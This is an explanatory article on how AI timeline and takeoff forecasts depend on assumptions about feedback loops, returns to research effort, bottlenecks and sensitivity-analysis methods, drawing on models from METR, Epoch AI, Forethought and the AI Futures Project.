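# How sensitive AI timeline forecasts are to assumptions about feedback loops, diminishing returns and bottlenecks

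## How a timeline model turns assumptions into a date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Some forecasters survey experts or read prediction markets. Others build a quantitative model, a set of equations that projects today's measurements forward, and forecast the date when the projection crosses a threshold. Sensitivity analysis systematically changes the model's numbers to see how the date moves, which matters here because many of those numbers are uncertain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents one of the more detailed models, bases only some of its parameter values on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research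 organisation RAND, calls for transparent sensitivity analyses of the most influential models.

### The parts most models share

A timeline model needs a milestone, and the choice of milestone can affect the date more than anything else in the model. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Older models mostly forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Several newer ones forecast narrower milestones.

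The nearest of these is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as the point at which the company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) applies a similar test, that the company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, including AI research. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further off still, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

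The modeller then chooses a quantity that grows over time and can be compared with the milestone. Most models use effective compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines this as physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency in the documentation for its economic model GATE. If a company gets ten times as many chips and its software gets five times as much out of each chip, its effective compute rises fiftyfold.

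The software factor in that product is hard to measure. To say that software has become twice as efficient, modellers must judge that an old system and a new one are equally capable, which requires a measure of capability. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score, and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Other modellers use the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes with a stated probability. Whichever measure they use, modellers must also guess which value corresponds to the milestone.

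The model also needs an assumption about how fast its inputs grow. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* lets users adjust four components: investment in training, the price-performance of hardware, algorithmic progress, and the compute that the milestone requires. Users set algorithmic progress directly there, while models with a feedback loop calculate it, because in them better AI does some of the research that produces the next improvement.

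METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has written down a compact version of the loop. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) it takes three equations:

S′ = R × S^(1−β)

R = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ

f = logistic[ v × (log(C × S) − log E) ]

S is the software level, and S′ is the speed at which it rises. R is research input, which combines human labour L with computing power C. AI can do a fraction f of AI research tasks, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. The logistic function turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and v sets how steep the curve is.

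In the model's feedback loop, better software raises effective compute, C × S, which raises f, the share of tasks automated. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1−f). This increases research input, so software improves faster than it otherwise would. When f rises from 50% to 90%, the labour multiplier rises from 2 to 10, a fivefold gain. Research input grows by much less because labour is raised to the power α. At α = 0.25, which is within METR's range, five times the labour yields only about 1.5 times the research input.

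GATE contains a wider loop, in which automation raises economic output and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

### Three kinds of assumption

One group of assumptions sets the strength of the feedback, which is how much automation a given gain in capability brings and how much research that automation then yields. In METR's equations, this strength depends mostly on v and α.

The model represents diminishing returns with β, the idea difficulty. Dividing the first equation by S gives a growth rate of R × S^(−β), so at β = 0.5, quadrupling the software level halves the growth rate unless research input rises to compensate. Once AI has taken over all the research, whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns depends on r, the returns to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that progress fades over time if r is below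 1.

Bottlenecks are inputs that run short and hold back the rest. The unautomated share of tasks, 1−f, is one, because the remaining human work limits how fast a project can go. Computing power is another. Epoch AI's GATE includes several bottlenecks, among them a steep cost for expanding chip production quickly and a ceiling on computation from heat dissipation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows that if compute drives software progress and AI labour cannot replace it, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

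The same assumption can have little effect on the date of AC and a large effect on the date of superintelligence. Before AC, humans still do much of the research, and growth in chips and staff sustains progress whether or not the feedback loop is strong. Later, progress depends more on the loop, and its effects compound. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year, and each further doubling takes either 1.2 or 0.7 times as long as the one before. Two doublings then take 2.2 or 1.7 years, a gap of six months, while ten take 26 or 3.2 years.

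Only the one-year starting point is invented. The ratio of 1.2 is the median case in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* when nothing improves after full automation except research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The ratio of 0.7 comes from the same group's previous model, with compute held fixed. That model's actual forecasts add growth in compute, which shortens the slow case. *TasteVal* (2026) notes that the speed of progress after full coding automation in the AI Futures model depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. METR's model has no separate term for taste, so METR offers it as a guide to when AC or SAR will arrive, but not to progress after that.

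Some bottlenecks may not slow progress until late in the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often expect delays between SAR and TED-AI, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI research. A company could automate its own research on schedule and still need years to build an AI that masters other fields, so evidence about when AI research will be automated doesn't settle how long the later step will take.

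### The simplest sensitivity result

Take away the loop and the bottlenecks and what remains is an exponential trend. If a quantity starts at its present level and doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches a target is

waiting time = d × log₂(target / present level)

The logarithm counts how many doublings are left, and d says how long each one lasts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can complete 2-hour tasks today, the milestone needs 2,048-hour tasks (about a working year), and the time horizon doubles every 6 months. The target is 1,024 times the current horizon, or ten doublings away, so the wait is 60 months. If the doubling time is really 9 months, which is 50% longer, the wait is also 50% longer, at 90 months. If instead the target is 50% higher, at 3,072 hours, the wait grows by only three and a half months. This is because the wait is proportional to the doubling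 time but grows only with the logarithm of the target.

That protection has limits, because people disagree far more about targets than about growth rates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discusses whether AC needs a time horizon of one month or of 100 years. The two differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings, which would take almost three and a half years even at a fast four months per doubling.

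The present level is also inside the logarithm, and uncertainty about it can move the date more than one would expect. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* applies the formula to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, so that no help at all counts as zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts uplift at 2x today and 20x at AC, with a doubling time of 5 months. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the target to 32x adds less than four months. But if present uplift is 1.04x, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, AI makes programmers only 4% faster today. The quantity then starts at 0.04 and needs nearly nine doublings to reach 19, which takes about 44 months, roughly twice as long as from 2x.

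### Ways of testing sensitivity

The 9-month and 3,072-hour variants above each changed one input and held the others fixed. This kind of test takes the least work and is the easiest to interpret, but it cannot detect interactions between inputs. In the invented example, lengthening the doubling time from 6 to 9 months adds 30 months to the wait, and so does raising the target 32-fold. Making both changes adds 75 months rather than 60, because each of the five extra doublings takes 9 months instead of 6.

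Modellers in many fields stop at this test anyway. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review, covers 18 papers in economics and finance. Eight contained a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and five a global one, which varies all the inputs across their ranges. Yet 16 of the 18 used nonlinear models, where inputs can be expected to interact.

Changing several inputs at once shows how they interact. METR found that its forecast would not readily move past 2036 unless automation was slow and diminishing returns were steep. But the number of combinations quickly becomes large. Testing every combination of three values for each of METR's eight parameters takes 6,561 runs, and the original AI Futures Model has 33 parameters.

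Monte Carlo simulation gets around this by sampling. The modeller gives every input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of dates. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports 10,000 such draws, then a second batch with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. The second batch is a useful check because the spread of dates reflects only the distributions the modeller chose. The shape of a distribution matters as well as its range. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns to research effort, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so the median is 1.2. A uniform distribution over the same range would have a median of 2.0, well above the level at which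 progress starts to accelerate.

Correlations between inputs are easier to overlook. In the invented example, if the doubling time can fall anywhere between 3 and 9 months and the number of doublings left anywhere between 8 and 12, the standard deviation of the wait is about 19 months when the two are drawn independently. It rises to 24 months if slower doubling always goes with more doublings left, and falls to 11 if slower doubling always goes with fewer. METR sampled its basic assumptions independently, while the AI Futures Project linked the speed at which AI improves at coding to the speed at which it improves at research taste. This is partly why early arrival and fast takeoff go together in the project's results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that 17% of all runs had a taste feedback at least as strong as in the group's previous model, compared with 35% of the runs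 that reached superhuman coding in 2027.

To find out which input is responsible for the spread in a Monte Carlo run, a modeller can fix one input at a possible true value, see how much the spread narrows, and average the result over the values that input might take. In the same example with independent draws, learning the true doubling time would cut the standard deviation from 19 months to about 7. Learning the true target would cut it only to about 17, even though the target is uncertain by a factor of sixteen and the doubling time by a factor of three. This is probably the most useful test for deciding what to measure next, but if an overconfident modeller gives an input too narrow a range, that input will look as though it hardly matters.

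When new evidence arrives, a modeller can run a different kind of test by discarding every run that disagrees with it. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026, after they interpreted METR's findings about Anthropic as implying that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. The surviving runs had a median SAR date of February 2027. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the dates later. Filtering automatically accounts for interactions and correlations between assumptions, but it relies on both the observation and the model being right. Even in the most aggressive of the group's earlier forecasts, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When so few runs survive, the model itself may need changing, and the group went on to look for reasons why it had been wrong.

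Changing a model's structure means rewriting its equations. Replacing the AI Futures Model's upward-curving time-horizon trend with a plain exponential delayed Kokotajlo's AC date by five years, to 2034. The same exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030, so the effect of a structural change also depends on the parameters. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits research taste into two skills: judging which small experiments will work at scale, and judging whether a better score means a better system. In its model, TED-AI arrives in February 2029 if progress on the second skill is slow, and in June 2027 if progress on both is equal.

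No one can list every structure worth trying, and the other tests cannot detect an assumption that has no parameter. The AI Futures Project's previous model implicitly treated software progress as getting no harder over time. Its builders had not realised this, and varying the model's existing inputs would not have exposed it. When they rebuilt the model, the date for superhuman coding, with parameters at their medians, moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes roughly two of those years to a weaker effect from early automation (including the addition of the missing diminishing returns), another year to counting experiment compute as an input, and about one to revised parameter estimates.

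## Diminishing returns to AI research

The diminishing returns missing from the AI Futures Project's previous model are a familiar subject in economics. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour over time to keep improving at the same rate, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Timeline modellers describe the effect with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies:

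dS/dt = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

This is the first of METR's equations with two added symbols, δ and λ. S, R and β still stand for the software level, research input and idea difficulty, and dS/dt means the same as S′. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much extra parallel research helps. At λ = 0.6, doubling the research input raises the speed of progress by only 52%, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. METR's exponents on labour and compute already include λ.

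Economists call this a law of motion because it gives the rate of change at any moment based on the state at that moment.

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of δ × R^λ × S^(−β). To keep it steady while S doubles, R has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Put the other way round, each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of software, and this ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

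At r = 2, research effort has to rise by 41% for each doubling of software. At r = 0.5, it has to quadruple. (The usual definition refers to cumulative effort, but in a steadily growing field cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort does.)

### Once AI does all the research

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. Suppose instead that AI has taken over all of it and that hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R = k × S for some constant k. Putting this into the law of motion gives

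dS/dt = δ × k^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate is now proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Because λ equals β × r, this means

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β(1−r))

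Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates how progress can slow down or speed up, using imaginary AIs that each write one paper a month. The first AI takes two months to write the two papers needed to double its efficiency, and the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four AIs take four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

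How much the threshold matters depends on how far away the target is. The table below sets β to 1 and gives times as multiples of the time the first doubling takes. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and thirty make it about a billion times better.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
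| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 13.9 | 97.5 |

If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 17, 30 or 42 months, depending on whether r is above, equal to or below 1. The difference is modest, given that r = 1 separates explosion from slowdown. Thirty doublings take 23 months, seven and a half years or 24 years. Two doublings take almost the same time in all three cases, at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 times as long as the first doubling. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters far more for a distant milestone than for one just after full automation, where it makes little difference.

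Software progress can also be very fast for a year even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and AI has already cut the software doubling time to one month. They set λ rather than β to 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings still make software about 30 times better in a little under a year. They say this is very roughly comparable to how fast the best AI systems improve today, including the gains from growing hardware.

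The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β. Davidson and Houlden's median values in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* are r = 1.2 and β = 0.25. With these values, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, rather than 87%. Ten doublings take 8.6 units of time, and thirty take 19, which is two and a half times as long as thirty take in the table. Modellers who use the same r could therefore differ by years on when superintelligence arrives.

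The equation also gives impossible results when r is above 1. With r = 1.2 and β = 1, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that infinitely many fit into 7.7 units of time. Any forecast of a distant target therefore also needs an assumption about where software stops improving.

### How researchers estimate r

No AI company is fully automated yet, so researchers estimate r from the period in which humans did the work. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson give a crude example for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which puts r at about 4. The 7% is a weak measure of growth in research effort because most programmers and graduates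 never work on improving algorithms.

The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each update. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time needed for the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible.

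For the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement for each, which it compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. It started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and updated them using that rate. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard form of logic puzzle. None of these is statistically significantly above 1, though all are far above Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

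For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson considered this the most relevant estimate. They reasoned that improvements in fine-tuning or in the tools around a model multiply the effect of better training algorithms, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. These adjustments brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduced it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical figures come from years when hardware was growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens without hardware growth.

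*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) repeated the exercise and added language models. It measured effort by the number of papers in each field in the research catalogue OpenAlex, and used the same method of updating vague assumptions on one growth rate. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both straddle the threshold.

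They also tried a second measure that doesn't depend on counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill express these as continuous growth rates of 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, and weight compute at two thirds of research input because that is roughly its share of research spending. Dividing output growth by input growth gives

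r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The compute share is a guess based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, but it has little effect on r, which is 0.99 at the low value of 59% and 0.93 at the high value of 75%. Counting OpenAI's inputs instead of papers matters much more, because it moves language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues turned the paper-based estimates into a time. They averaged the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The growth rate then rises in proportion to S^0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress 1.31 times as fast and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They take the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, from recent estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient.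 Adding up nine shrinking intervals gives

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The time to reach the tenfold speed-up is sensitive to r. With β kept at 1.01, it is about 31 months at r = 1.2, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range of central estimates, and 9 months at r = 1.9, the top of that range. If r is 1 or below, the tenfold speed-up never happens.

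The time to a tenfold speed-up also depends on λ, whose estimate is less reliable than that of r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers got in each other's way less as their numbers grew. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. A single growth rate isn't enough to determine both λ and β, and they hope only that the ratio between the two is about right. If λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, and β falls in proportion so that r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 37 months instead of 17.

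Chan and colleagues' assumption that progress starts at today's pace has the opposite effect. Full automation would probably cause an immediate jump in research effort, which would shorten every later interval in proportion. Their calculation also omits limits on compute and data and holds r constant. It is useful for showing what an r of 1.4 would imply, but it is a poor central forecast.

### Adding a starting jump and a ceiling

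Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes both the jump and an eventual ceiling. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds hardware fixed from then on. Three inputs largely determine the results.

The initial speed-up is the factor by which full automation raises the pace of software progress. AI researchers gave estimates of 10x or 28x in surveys, depending on how the interviewers asked. A simple calculation gives 15x. Having 30 times as many workers makes progress only about 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and have limited compute, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy discoveries. They assume that software has recently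 doubled every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling after automation takes 11 days.

Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They put the remaining input, the distance to the limits of software, at 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. Since effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. To estimate the distance, they start with the guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. They then add the gains they think possible beyond human learning, for example from better data. They say this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

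Each time software doubles in the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount, set so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress can therefore speed up at first and slow down later. In the median case, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after a little under two tenfold improvements. Progress peaks at only about a third above its starting speed.

Across all their Monte Carlo runs, Davidson and Houlden find a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. They attribute half of overall progress to software and half to hardware, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress.

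Changing one input at a time in their equations, while holding the others at their median values, shows how much each input contributes to the spread. The figures are approximate and give progress in the first year after full automation, measured in years of progress at the recent pace.

| Input (low, median, high) | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
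| Initial speed-up (2x, 8x, 32x) | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Distance to limits (6, 11, 16 years) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On this measure, r affects the result most. With r at 3.6, software reaches its ceiling within the year. The fourth input, the exponent on parallel labour, barely matters at the median because r is so close to 1 that there is little acceleration to magnify.

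For nearer targets, the initial speed-up matters as much as r. The first ten doublings take 0.8 to 13 months across the range of initial speed-ups, and 2 to 25 months across the range of r. The distance to the limits has little effect in the table only because r is at its median there. With r at 3.6, raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 years of progress increases the first year's progress from 6 years to almost 16. Davidson and Houlden find that ten years of progress in one year requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until software gets close to it.

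One of their variants shows the same pattern. It starts before full automation, lets the speed-up build gradually, and raises the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling to 14 years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%.

### Weak points in the estimates

The most serious objection to these estimates is that compute grew alongside research effort in all the data, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the added compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. An idea like that is worth much less to a company whose compute has stopped growing.

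Ho and Whitfill put a number on this. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input and stays fixed, then doubling the AI workforce raises research input by much less than double, and r falls to a third of its measured value. This takes their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 down to between 0.4 and 0.6, all of them below the threshold. (The size of the correction depends on how easily extra labour can replace experiments.)

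Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Work on prompting or on the tools around a model also needs few large runs. Still, Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware would lower r substantially.

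Davidson and Houlden reduce r for fixed hardware by nearly as much as Ho and Whitfill do, although their conclusions differ more. Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 in steps. They start from 1.4 for computer vision, double it because more capable AI is worth more than extra copies, and multiply by about 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run, which gives 4. Their two deductions for fixed hardware then lower r to 1.7, a cut of 57%, compared with Ho and Whitfill's two thirds. Without the upward steps, the same 57% cut would lower r from 1.4 to 0.6. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends largely on how much those capability gains are worth.

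This makes the choice of software measure important. The derivation of r = 1 as the threshold assumed that research input grows in proportion to S. This holds if S measures how efficiently a company can run its AI, because halving the compute needed to run each AI worker doubles the number of workers. Most estimates of r for AI instead use training efficiency, which is based on the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Training efficiency can double up to twice as often as running efficiency. If researchers find a way to halve a model's size without reducing its performance, it needs half as much compute to run but only a quarter as much to train, since a smaller model also needs less data. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduce the estimate of 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run trained models. They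 take this as a sign that r could exceed 1 even without capability gains, but the calculation leaves out their deductions for fixed hardware, which would lower the range to roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

Davidson and Houlden reply that a company can use better training methods to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. They estimate that using a twofold efficiency gain this way is worth about two doublings of the workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Chan and colleagues similarly observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for the estimate of two doublings is indirect. Ho and Whitfill argue that if S is supposed to measure intelligence, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower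 r again.

Even an estimate of r that is correct today might be too high by the time AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden allow for this in their last step, which lowers their estimate from 1.7 to 1.2. They suppose that software can improve tenfold ten more times before reaching its limits and that r falls by 0.17 each time, so three such improvements by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5. By the same reasoning, r depends on when full automation arrives. An explosion is more likely if automation arrives early, while software has more room to improve, than if it arrives late, when researchers may already have used up much of that room.

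Nobody knows whether r falls in a straight line. It might drop soon after automation if further gains require enormous experiments, or hold up until the last tenfold improvement. Erdil and Barnett, sceptics to whom Davidson and Houlden respond, doubt that a software-only explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement. If it didn't, the feedback would hardly matter, since at r = 1.2 and β = 1 it would shorten the time needed for a tenfold gain by about 14%. Eth and Davidson argue that there is no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, because humans were merely the first species intelligent enough to do science. But the ceiling in the simulation is far beyond anything observed so far, and the largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold over three years.

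The data on research effort are also incomplete. A count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models, which rely on residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision research. OpenAI's payroll misses the academic work that its staff build on. Ho and Whitfill think this probably makes r look too low, because academic research has been growing more slowly than the companies, so including it would mean less growth in effort for the same growth in software. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

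Jones's law of motion may not hold when the number of researchers grows very quickly. He developed it for economies in which that number grows by a few percent a year, whereas an AI workforce could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current software level limits how much extra research can help at any moment, but it is harder to fit to data.

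Training time is one such delay, as the largest runs last for months. Eth and Davidson respond that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. When Davidson and Houlden added such a rule to their simulation, the chance of three years of progress in one year changed by only one percentage point. The rule spreads the acceleration over a longer period, but it also makes the later slowdown milder.

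Ho and Whitfill doubt that further statistical analysis of the same historical data will settle the value of r, and they propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves the software. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though a full test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few organisations have.

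## How much of AI research can be automated

The threshold of r = 1 applies once AI does all the research. AI now does part of it, and the size of that part depends on the measure. Chan and colleagues report two figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the company's approved code. But in August, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. As long as people have to do some of the tasks, better AI speeds up only the others, which keeps the feedback loop weak.

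### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days remain, so the project goes ten times as fast. More generally, if automated tasks take no time and nobody can skip the rest,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is again the automated share of the work. The speed-up is 10 at f = 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the pace, just as automating the first half of the work did. At Anthropic's 26%, even instantaneous AI could make research only 1.35 times as fast. (Putting the 80% for code into the formula gives 5, but that would be right only if research consisted entirely of writing code.)

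AI also takes time to do its tasks. If it does a fraction f of the work, s times as fast as people would, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f + f/s), a formula known as Amdahl's law. With f at 90% and s at 10, the project goes 5.3 times as fast, rather than 10 times. Raising s to 100 would increase the speed-up to 9.2, and so would raising f to 99%. Doing both would increase it to 50.

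Forecasts therefore depend on which curve f follows as it approaches 100%. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If the human share of the work keeps shrinking by the same percentage each month, AI reaches 90% in about mid-2029. If f instead follows a logistic curve over time, the S-shape in METR's equations, it reaches 90% around the start of 2027. Two figures from one company aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Chan and colleagues also point to a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

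### When one task can partly replace another

The 1/(1 − f) rule assumes that research needs every task in a fixed proportion, but laboratories have some flexibility. If checking results by hand is slow, a team can run more automated experiments and check fewer of them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks can't replace each other. Between 0 and 1, they partly can, but the scarcest task still limits overall progress.

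Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the most research input that L people can achieve if they have unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks and concentrate on the others:

maximum research input = L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, this reduces to the simple rule. The table gives the maximum as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

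| Automated share, f | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. These gains in research input produce smaller gains in speed. If λ is 0.6, a hundredfold rise in research input makes progress about 16 times as fast.

Nobody has estimated σ between human and AI researchers, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so modellers borrow values from elsewhere. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues for bottlenecks equivalent to a σ of about 0.5. (Charles Jones, who published the law of motion, is a different economist.) Benjamin Jones relies partly on an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median near that value. However, that study looked at differences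 between people, not between people and machines. Experience with computers also suggests bottlenecks. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. How much AI helps depends on what share of tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In Jones's main example, machines start with half the tasks and a third of the budget. If they became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, research would speed up only 2.25-fold. The limit would rise to fourfold if they also took over 25% of people's tasks, and to 225-fold if they took over 90%.

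In this example, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over roughly half of people's tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity required of the machines falls sharply, from about 100 times its starting level if they take over 60% of the tasks to ten times if they take over 80%.

These numbers are for research in general, where the machines include microscopes and particle accelerators. Jones expects much larger gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is mostly digital but relies on experiments, so its gains probably fall in between.

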